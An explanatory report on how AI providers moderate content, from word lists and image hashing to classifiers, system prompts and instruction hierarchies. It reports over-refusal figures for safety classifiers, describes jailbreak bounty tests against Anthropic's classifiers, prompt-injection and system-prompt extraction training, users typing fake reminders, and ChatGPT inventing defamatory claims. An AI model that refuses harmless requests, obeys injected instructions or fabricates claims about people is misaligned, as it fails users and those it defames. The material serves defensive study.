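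Programmers call mistaken matches the Scunthorpe problem, after the English town whose residents had trouble opening AOL accounts in 1996 because its name contains an obscenity. Matching only whole words solves that problem, but not the problem of words with several meanings. In 2008 a news site run by the American Family Association, a conservative Christian group, automatically changed "gay" to "homosexual", so its coverage of the sprinter Tyson Gay called him "Tyson Homosexual". Midjourney's block on "cervix" had a similar flaw, because doctors and patients use the word too. Whole-word matching is also harder in languages such as Chinese and Thai, which are written without spaces between words.

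Word lists work best when the string itself is the problem, as with a leaked password or the address of a fraudulent website. Such a string has few innocent uses and cannot be paraphrased. Word lists work less well for people's names, because many people can share a name and most sentences that contain it are harmless.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It displayed an error message and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same behaviour for Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, two American law professors. Other users found that ChatGPT also stopped at the names of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; David Faber, a presenter on the business channel CNBC; and Guido Scorza, an Italian data-protection regulator.

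Hood's name was probably the first on the list. According to Fortune (2023), ChatGPT had listed Hood among the people found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, which is owned by the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers said he had reported the bribes and was never charged. He threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. About a month after the threat, a reader of the technology blog Techdirt noticed that ChatGPT broke off at Hood's name.

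Several details suggest that a crude check, separate from the model, was applied to ChatGPT's answers. The error appeared even when the user had not typed the name in its ordinary form, if the answer would have contained it. A slightly different version of Zittrain's name got through. ChatGPT sometimes stopped just before the name and sometimes a couple of syllables into it, as one would expect from a filter running alongside the streamed text. Ars Technica found that OpenAI's developer interface handled all the names normally, so the block was in the ChatGPT app, not the underlying model.

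OpenAI confirmed only part of the story, telling *The Guardian* that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer. It lifted the block on that name within about a week of the discovery. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a republished *New York Times* article, adds that the tool had flagged the name for privacy protection. Company spokesperson Metin Parlak said ChatGPT may withhold certain information about people to protect their privacy, but would not comment on individual cases.

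Zittrain learned more by asking OpenAI staff himself, and he reports their answer in an essay for *The Atlantic* that also appears in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025). They told him that ChatGPT treated a tiny number of names this way, either because of privacy requests or because the model repeatedly produced false claims about those people. The filter was a patch from early 2023. Zittrain had never complained about ChatGPT's answers about him. Apparently someone at the company had spot-checked its answers about a few professors, found fabrications and added him to the list.

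The rest is inference, with uneven support. Ars Technica concluded that the filter began with Hood and that OpenAI probably added the other names after complaints about false statements. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called this speculation. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that OpenAI knew of his reporting and had not disputed it, which is weak evidence because companies leave many articles uncorrected. Zittrain's essay, published two weeks later, supports Edwards on the filter's approximate date and purpose. But Zittrain's own case shows that a name could get onto the list without a complaint. A lawsuit did not guarantee inclusion either, since ChatGPT could write the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023.

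Turley's case fits the theory fairly well. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against him and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. He said OpenAI never contacted him. Scorza had publicised his requests that OpenAI stop ChatGPT from using his personal information. Nobody has offered more than a guess about Faber.

The David Mayer whom OpenAI's tool flagged may have been a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used the name as an alias. Mayer's family said the coincidence had disrupted his travel, payments and academic correspondence until his death. OpenAI would not say whether he was the man its tool had flagged. If he was, he was the victim of two bad name matches.

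A block on a name affects everyone who shares it. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil named David Mayer. An outsider could also interrupt other people's sessions by getting ChatGPT to read a listed name. The error message did not mention a list, so users could not tell what had gone wrong. A company can easily audit a word list it holds, but outsiders had to reconstruct this one by typing in names.

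It is unclear whether ChatGPT still has such a list. In December 2024 Zittrain described the patch as largely unmodified, and OpenAI told him that a more refined replacement was on its to-do list.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

A provider stores hashes of child sexual abuse images to check its users' uploads against, because possessing the images themselves is a crime in most countries. A hash is a short number computed from a file. Child-protection organisations can distribute lists of hashes without distributing the images.

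An exact hash depends on every bit of the file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Identical files always get the same hash, and different files practically never do. The filter therefore only has to look up the file's hash in a table. But if someone changes a single pixel, the file gets a completely different hash. Many apps compress pictures when people share them, which is enough to prevent a match.

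A perceptual hash is designed to give similar pictures similar hashes. One of the simplest versions shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares, then records a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each other square. The resulting 64 bits describe the rough pattern of light and dark, which barely changes if someone resizes or compresses the picture. To compare two pictures, the filter counts the bits that differ and reports a match if the count is no higher than a set limit. Meta's PDQ and Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which OpenAI recommends to developers, are more elaborate. According to Tech Policy Press, PhotoDNA still dominates the detection of known abuse images.

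The limit on differing bits involves the same tradeoff as a classifier's threshold. Suppose the filter accepts up to five differing bits out of 64. If the bits were random, two unrelated pictures would match about once in 2.2 trillion comparisons. A provider that checks a billion uploads against ten million hashes makes 10 quadrillion comparisons, so it would get about 4,500 false matches. The real number would probably be higher because many pictures have the same broad pattern, such as a bright sky above dark ground. Longer hashes, such as PDQ's 256-bit hashes, help reduce false matches.

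Both kinds of hash detect only material that someone has already discovered, verified and listed. An image generator normally makes a new picture, so no list can contain its hash. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from the free safety software developer ROOST, makes this point about all newly created abuse material, including new photographs. A perceptual hash might still match if a generator had only lightly altered a known picture.

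The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives companies' reports of child sexual abuse material, offers a list of hashes for AI-generated abuse images. The list helps a provider recognise a copy of a listed image when a user uploads it, but providers need classifiers to detect new images when a model generates them. For ChatGPT's image generator, OpenAI checks the request, any pictures the user supplies and the generated image before the user sees it.

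### What providers find in uploads

People upload abuse images to chatbots as well as asking for new ones. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who upload such images and ask the model to describe them in detail, or who use them in sexual role-play. OpenAI compared uploads with hashes from its own child-safety team and from Thorn, a non-profit that develops detection tools. It also used Thorn's classifier to find abuse images that were not on any hash list.

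In a letter to two US senators, Park (2024), who led OpenAI's policy work in the United States and Canada, described another source of hashes. NCMEC's Take It Down service lets people act against sexual pictures of themselves from before they turned 18. It computes the hash on the person's own device, so they do not have to send the picture to anyone. OpenAI checked all image uploads against these hashes, except those from customers who met strict conditions for an exemption.

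Hash matching produced 12,614 (84%) of the 15,079 reports Anthropic sent to NCMEC between January and June 2026, according to the company's *System Trust and Reporting*. A classifier for previously unknown material produced 2,018 (13%), and another 193 reports concerned other dangers to children, such as grooming, trafficking or an imminent risk of harm. Anthropic does not account for the remaining 254.

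The hash and classifier figures cover files that users uploaded to Anthropic's own services, not forbidden images or text that Claude generated. They also don't show that 84% of abusive uploads were already known, because hash matching catches most copies of listed images, while the classifier misses an unknown share of new ones. If the two categories don't overlap, about one in seven of these image reports would not exist without the classifier. ROOST warns that hotline figures in general reflect how much companies detect and report, so they can rise even when abuse does not.

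A single report can also cover several images. According to Park, OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports covering 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, or more than three per report on average.

### OpenAI's detection tool of November 2026

In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a classifier for child sexual abuse images that are not on any hash list. Vetted organisations can use it for free. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate it, which matters because US law makes it illegal even to test an AI model by trying to produce such images. The classifier gives a separate signal for material that may be AI-generated, and OpenAI describes it as the first broadly available tool to do so.

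Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, 300 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 300, so its precision would be about 58% instead of 30%. Reviewers would see far fewer innocent family photographs for each real case.

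Results from early users are harder to compare. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video generators, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but a company may decide not to ban someone even when the flag is correct. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

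OpenAI also published a model card, a document that describes a model's training data, test results and known weaknesses. ROOST calls it the first for any classifier of this kind. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, pointed out a large gap in the test results. The main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the images in the first group and 10% to 15% in the others. If the test images resemble real ones, the classifier is between two and a half and four times as likely to miss abuse images of Black children as those of children in the other groups.

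Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless praised OpenAI for publishing the figures. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, which had connected the classifier to its review software for the launch, so the praise is not entirely independent. But their main argument does not depend on that connection. The makers of competing classifiers have published no comparable results, so nobody can tell whether those classifiers have a smaller or larger gap.

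The model card also reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI had not yet tested the classifier on video. The card explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision in real traffic, where abuse images are much rarer. An organisation using the classifier therefore needs people to review what it flags and a way to report confirmed cases to NCMEC.

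## Classifiers that score prompts and answers

The question "What do grown-ups toast with at midnight?" got past the word list, but a classifier can recognise it as a question about alcohol if its training included enough similar questions. Much of the work of building a classifier is finding such examples and getting people to read and label them. Examples are hard to find when an offence is rare.

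### How OpenAI built its moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI built the model behind its moderation service for developers. The model is old, but few providers have described this work in as much detail.

The team first defined five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It divided some of them by severity and specified what was acceptable, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted to comment on it. These finer divisions reduced disagreement among the labellers, who sort examples into categories. The finished model gives eight scores, one for each main category and one each for sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence.

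Models trained on public collections of abusive text did badly on OpenAI's real traffic. The collections consisted mostly of short passages from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while OpenAI's customers sent much longer texts. But labelling real traffic at random would have wasted most of the labellers' time. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts, or about four in 10,000, involved self-harm.

OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. The model scored a large random batch of real traffic. From this batch, the team picked a random sample, plus texts with high scores and texts with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. High-scoring texts were likely to be violations, and uncertain ones helped the model learn to separate violations from acceptable text. The random sample kept part of the training data similar to ordinary traffic.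 Once people had labelled the selected texts, the team retrained the model and repeated the process.

The team compared the method with purely random selection over three rounds. In each round, the model scored 500,000 texts and labellers received about 2,000 of them. The table converts the reported percentages into the number of violations in a batch of 2,000.

| Category | Random selection | Active learning |
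|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 30 | 511 |
| Violence | 10 | 198 |
| Harassment | 11 | 128 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 37 |
| Hateful threats | fewer than 1 | 13 |

About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. Active learning also improved the classifier more than random selection did in every category.

The model sometimes learned the wrong patterns from the violations the team found. One public dataset contained 21 examples with the phrase "all immigrants", 17 of them hateful, and the model came to treat the phrase itself as hate. It also gave high hate scores to texts containing a "#", probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets. To find such mistakes, the team deleted words from each example for as long as the score stayed high. That cut the average text from 722 characters to 16, and about 97% of the shortened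 texts were unsafe. The other 3% exposed faults in the model, such as a full stop that raised the score.

The team fixed some of these faults with 69,000 artificial sentences built from templates. A sentence might call either an ethnic group or a blanket selfish, so that the model could not rely on the insult or the name of the group alone. The team measured the effect by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a classifier's performance across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses scores roughly the base rate. For hate, the artificial sentences raised the score from 0.42 to 0.55, and adding 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic raised it to 0.84.

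Only about 5% of the training texts were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested the model on those languages. The model still gave higher hate scores to texts that contained the word "gay".

### The people who labelled the text

OpenAI's auditors checked the labels by rereading, for each category, ten texts that labellers had marked as violations and ten that the model had classified as probable violations. They did not choose texts at random, because violations were so rare. They calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. For example, a precision of 90% and a recall of 30% give an F1 of 45%.

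The team also used the model to find bad labels. It split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and had each model score the other half. Auditors then checked a sample of the texts where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the sample had the wrong label, people relabelled every text where the two differed.

Markov and colleagues give no agreement rate for OpenAI's labellers. They cite a 2016 study of hate speech in which the author, expert labellers and amateurs agreed on only 14% of cases, mostly because the others did not see hate where the author did. Feminist and anti-racist activists in that study also differed systematically from ordinary crowd workers. A company can reduce such disagreement with detailed instructions, as OpenAI did, but labellers may then consistently apply a questionable rule. A majority vote can erase the judgement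 of the group that a remark targets. Markov and colleagues also cite later research that trained models on the individual votes without losing accuracy.

OpenAI hired its labellers through outside companies, which the paper does not name. Sama, which employed people in Nairobi, was one company that did this kind of work for OpenAI. Billy Perrigo investigated Sama's contracts with OpenAI in the *Time* article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic* (2023), using internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI confirmed to *Time* that Sama's employees had contributed to its tool for detecting toxic content. The dates suggest that this tool was the classifier in the paper or an early version of it.

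About three dozen workers read passages on sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, some of which described the abuse of children in graphic detail. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Three workers told *Time* they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama put the number at 70 and said workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax.

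All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse committed in front of a child. They had access to counsellors, but said the sessions were unhelpful and that pressure to be productive made them rare. Sama disputed this. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama limited their exposure to explicit material.

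The paper likewise describes labellers vetted by counsellors, warned of the risks and free to opt out. Sama's workers described different conditions, though the paper's account may accurately reflect what the contracts promised or conditions at another company. Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate project that involved collecting images, some of them illegal. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication for the illegal images. In July 2023, former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their conditions.

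### Setting thresholds and testing on fresh traffic

A provider can set a threshold by first deciding what share of conversations it will tolerate blocking. Suppose it is willing to block one in a thousand for harassment. It scores 100,000 recent conversations and sets the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. It then scores a set of known violations to see how many exceed the threshold. If too few do, the provider can accept more false positives or improve the classifier. Some of the hundred blocked conversations may be real harassment, so it probably blocks somewhat fewer than one in a thousand acceptable conversations.

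Each category needs its own threshold because both the harm and the classifier's ability vary by category. A service for adult fiction might allow erotica but would want to catch nearly all sexual content involving minors, even if that meant many false alarms. On real traffic, the precision-recall result of OpenAI's 2022 model was 0.94 for sexual content but only 0.45 for harassment. Rarity doesn't explain the gap, because hate was rarer than harassment and still reached 0.84. Harassment probably depends more on who is speaking to whom, which may not be clear from the text.

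Providers need to test a classifier's threshold on their own traffic, because two filters that refuse equally often on public data can differ in use. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes two systems set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. On Anthropic's live traffic, one refused 0.073% of queries, nearly twice the other's 0.038%.

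Traffic and rules also change. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a classifier of the 2022 type is not given the written policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. If the provider changes the policy, people have to correct the affected labels and the provider has to retrain the model.

### Small models with fixed categories

Companies that don't want to build a classifier can download one, such as a model from Meta's Llama Guard family, one of the best known. Meta made the first version in 2023 by training a small language model, Llama 2-7B, on examples in six categories (*Opir*, 2026). The model reads a prompt or an answer and labels it "safe" or "unsafe". Versions 2 and 3 use a longer list of categories from the industry consortium MLCommons (*Defensive M2S*, 2026).

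*TRACE* (2026) compares such models and lists Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 as accepting no custom categories and giving no explanations. The limit on categories is only partial, because Llama Guard receives its category list as part of its input. A developer can edit the list, but the model was trained mostly on the standard one. *Defensive M2S* describes the original Llama Guard as highly adaptable to new policies.

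*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) compares Llama 3 with and without Llama Guard 3. In English, checking both prompts and answers cut violations by 86% but roughly doubled refusals of harmless requests. Checking only the answers cut violations by 75% and raised those refusals by about a quarter. Adding the prompt check therefore caused most of the extra refusals and prevented relatively few violations. These percentages are relative to Llama 3's own rates on test prompts, so they do not measure what share of ordinary users would notice a difference.

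A classifier adds proportionally less computing when the chatbot it checks is larger. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, so it needs about 16 billion operations per token. That would roughly double the computing for a chatbot of the same size, but add only about 2% for one with 400 billion parameters.

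### Models that read a written policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of free models that take a policy and a text as input. A video game forum, for example, could write a policy on discussions of cheating, and the model would judge each post by it. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Developers can change the rules by editing the policy, without collecting new examples. OpenAI developed the method in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

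OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models classified each text under several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of texts, the smaller one on 43.6%, Safety Reasoner on 52.2%, and GPT-5 with reasoning on 43.2%. These scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. With five policies and unrelated errors, for example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right only 47% of the time.

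The larger model scored no higher than the smaller one on either test set. Both had an F1 of 82.9% on the set OpenAI published with its 2022 paper. On ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot, the smaller model scored 79.9% and the larger one 79.3%.

OpenAI does not report how many refusals the model adds. The number depends on the policy and on what the developer does with a verdict, so developers who want a figure have to run the model on their own traffic.

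The computing load comes mainly from the amount of text the model reads and writes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger model has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for any one token, fewer than Llama Guard 3 uses. But it has to read the policy as well as the message, then write its reasoning before it reaches a verdict. In some launches, OpenAI's safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power. The company uses smaller classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes lets the reasoner finish after the user has begun to see the answer.

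The written reasoning helps a developer find where a policy is unclear. It may not be a reliable record of why the model made its decision, since OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including statements that do not match the policy. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

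Outside tests support that concession. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a rival model, compared many classifiers on seven test sets. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 81.8. On its strict setting, Qwen3Guard, a family of fixed-category models from Alibaba, averaged 81.3 with 0.6 billion parameters and 83.6 with 8 billion. These tests cover standard harms, for which plenty of training examples exist, so they do little to measure how well a classifier can follow an unusual policy.

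The tests also differ in what they count as a violation. Changing the largest Qwen3Guard model from its loose to its strict setting raised its score on one test from 62.9 to 78.5 and lowered it on another from 89.3 to 82.2. A classifier can therefore gain or lose several points depending on how closely its rules match those of the people who labelled the test. Providers that choose a classifier by its published average face the same problem.

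Smaller models that check text against a policy now exist too. *UniGuard* (2026) names PolicyGuard, with 4 billion parameters, and DynaGuard, with 8 billion.

### Classifiers that follow an answer as it appears

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cover a much narrower field, mainly information that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with written rules on what was forbidden and what was allowed. The allowed list included high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, which helped limit needless refusals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers for both lists. Other programs translated and paraphrased these requests and answers to add variety.

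This approach spares people from reading and labelling thousands of harmful texts. OpenAI tried something similar in 2022, labelling each text GPT-3 wrote according to the instruction it had been given. Adding large amounts of this text made OpenAI's classifier worse. Better text generators probably explain part of the difference in results. Anthropic also had a narrower subject and removed examples in which the generator had refused to answer.

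The classifier for answers estimates at each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the output if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A separate classifier checks the prompt. On live traffic, the two classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic describes as not statistically significant.

For the human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. The company estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

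That result and the figure for refusals come from different versions of the system. People attacked an early version that refused far more harmless requests, while the 0.38 points were measured on a later version, which Anthropic had tested only with automated attacks. The Decoder reported that the company opened a public demonstration for a week in February 2025. Anthropic later acknowledged that participants in its bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak.

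In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic built the successor in stages. It began by judging each answer together with its prompt, then added the low-compute first check. The table gives the results for four designs. A serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Added computing (first generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Live queries refused |
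|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer judged together | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| The same, after a cheaper check | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The final system's savings in computation come from the probe, which reuses numbers that the guarded model already computes. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

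Training a probe to score unfinished answers is difficult because the labels apply to whole conversations. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and one then turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared paragraph. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without a penalty. The method also averages the scores over 16 tokens during training, so a single odd word has little effect.

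When the second classifier examines an exchange, the system combines the classifier's score with the probe's at nearly equal weight. In tests, the combination did better than either alone because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers. A probe alone had flagged more scientific requests that were harmless.

The reduction in added computation is large and fairly certain. If the first generation in the table added 23.7%, as in the 2025 paper, the final system adds less than 1%. Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%, when the baseline is the paper's own measurement of a first-generation system. The paper instead compares 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which makes the drop look larger.

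The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker still. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over 1,736 hours and found one serious jailbreak, but no method that worked on all eight questions. At the first generation's rate, they would have found three or four serious jailbreaks on average, and there was about a 12% chance of finding one or none. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, but testers build on their earlier attempts, so the true uncertainty is greater.

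The final system was not yet blocking anything, so the 0.05% is the share of queries it would have refused. The figure applies only to one narrow group of dangers. A filter for harassment or hate would face many more borderline cases, and Anthropic's results are no evidence that it could refuse so small a share.

### Anthropic pauses general releases

Anthropic's chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November, that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. The pause delayed some launches, according to the passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

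Press coverage partly confused this pause with another decision in the same essay. Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. CyberScoop's opening applies the six weeks to a model's release, but the release pause has no fixed length and depends on the classifiers.

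Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. That wording leaves open whether they missed too much misuse, blocked too many harmless requests, or both. A classifier that misses one harmful request in a hundred may be adequate for one model but not for a more capable one, because the more capable model's answer to that request can help someone do more damage.

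## Instructions that override the model's default behaviour

A classifier can stop a bad answer but cannot write a better one. To get a different answer, a provider or developer can give the model instructions, usually in the system prompt.

### How a system prompt works

A chatbot's model receives one sequence of tokens. The system prompt usually comes first, followed by the conversation so far and any search results, with markers between the parts showing where each came from. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The system prompt influences the answer only by changing these probabilities.

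The company with the cookery chatbot for children might write: "The users are children. Do not discuss alcoholic drinks. If a recipe needs one, suggest a substitute." A good model would then probably suggest sparkling apple juice when asked about midnight toasts, even though that question contains no word from the company's list. It would answer the wine vinegar question normally and suggest stock in place of port for the gravy.

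A word list catches every message that meets its conditions, but a model sometimes fails to follow an instruction. A small change of wording can affect whether it complies, and so can a long conversation, as the instruction becomes a smaller share of the text. Most chatbots also choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can get an acceptable answer one time and an unacceptable one the next. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), "It's not like these language models precisely understand their system prompts."

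Companies have to measure how often a model does what they want. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with more than 600 questions about the American midterm elections. Models should search the web to answer them because their training data is out of date. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 92% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 95%.

In another of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 election requests, half of them harmful and half legitimate. A model that failed 0.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score, so the test cannot firmly rule out 5,000 failures in a million similar requests.

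### Who can override whom

A developer's instructions may conflict with the provider's rules or with a user's request. OpenAI explains how its models should resolve such conflicts in its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants them to behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026 and groups the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

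The order of authority still runs from OpenAI to developers to users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the updated Model Spec with the old one and judged the two similar in philosophy and in practice.

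The table follows the explanation in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), with the cookery app added as an example.

| Kind of rule | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | OpenAI only | No help with making a bomb |
| Developer's instruction | The developer | A cookery app discusses only food |
| Firm default | A developer or user, by explicit instruction | Truthful and objective answers |
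| Loose default | A developer or user, even by implication | Tone and length |

For example, the model should not insult people by default, but a user who asks for a mocking "roast" should generally get one. A medical publisher that wants drug doses without the usual warnings is also changing a default, but neither the user nor the publisher can switch off a hard rule.

OpenAI considered it wrong to let the model decide which instructions serve society, because the company would then have had to settle moral questions for everyone through training. It preferred a few fixed prohibitions and many defaults that people can change.

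The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI is aiming for, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do. OpenAI says that training may lag behind a new version or accidentally teach the opposite of a rule, and that it cannot cover every situation. It adds that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. When the October version appeared, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

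### How models learn the order

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often gave instructions from a stranger's web page the same weight as those from the developer. They compared this to a computer that runs every program with full access to the machine. To address this, they trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow three levels of authority: the developer's system prompt, the user's messages, and text from search results and other tools.

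A model that ignored every instruction below the top level would be useless. A car dealer's chatbot, for example, should reply in Spanish if a user asks it to. The team therefore needed examples of instructions to follow as well as ones to ignore.

For the first group, the team split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed them at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system prompt. For the second group, the team trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. For example, if the developer asks for a Spanish translation and the user's text contains an instruction to print something else, the model should translate that instruction into Spanish.

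Training improved the model's resistance to system prompt extraction by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the team had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training examples. But the model did worse on two sets of harmless requests, one made up of basic questions about its system prompt and the other of requests that resembled jailbreaks. The team had designed both sets to be difficult and did not expect a noticeable effect in ordinary use.

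Wallace and colleagues also tried to get the same result without training, by describing the order of authority in the system prompt, but this worked far less well. A developer who writes "never ignore these instructions" relies on the model having already learned that the developer's text takes priority.

Later measurements show progress, but models still fail some tests. *IHEval* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on conflicts between levels, and the best open-weight model resolved only 48% correctly. OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports that additional training raised GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests of this kind from 84.1% to 94.1%. The remaining failure rate is about one in 17, though many of the tests were deliberate attempts to make the model fail, which are rare in ordinary conversations.

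Published research also addresses a simpler problem than the Model Spec does. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found no published training method that handled more than three or four levels of instructions, and none that penalised breaking a safety rule more heavily than ignoring a minor preference.

### Standing rules, reminders, rewritten prompts and routing

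A standing rule applies to every conversation. Anthropic trains Claude to treat political viewpoints evenly, and it repeats this instruction in the system prompt of every conversation on Claude.ai, its consumer app. A standing rule can also cover a gap in the model's knowledge. Claude's training data ended in April 2024, so it did not include the date of the snap election France called later that year. Anthropic changed the system prompt so that Claude would explain the limit of its knowledge more clearly, though the change did not give Claude the election date. Editing a system prompt takes far less time than retraining the model.

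A reminder enters the conversation only under certain conditions, such as when a classifier flags a message. Anthropic's extra instructions for suspected spam and malware work this way. In the system prompt it published for Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic mentions several other reminders, including ones about cybersecurity and copyright and one for long conversations, in which Claude may lose track of its instructions. A user could type a fake reminder, so Anthropic tells Claude that genuine ones never loosen its restrictions.

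Reminders make a classifier's false positives less harmful. If a classifier mistakes a novelist's scene for a real threat, a block ends the work, while a reminder may only make the next answer more cautious. The classifier can therefore use a lower threshold.

Image generators need another method because many draw what the prompt describes and cannot apply a list of rules. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains how ChatGPT rewrote requests before the image model received them. ChatGPT added detail, removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms, and specified characteristics for people the user had described only vaguely. OpenAI returned the rewritten prompt to developers with the picture so they could see what had changed.

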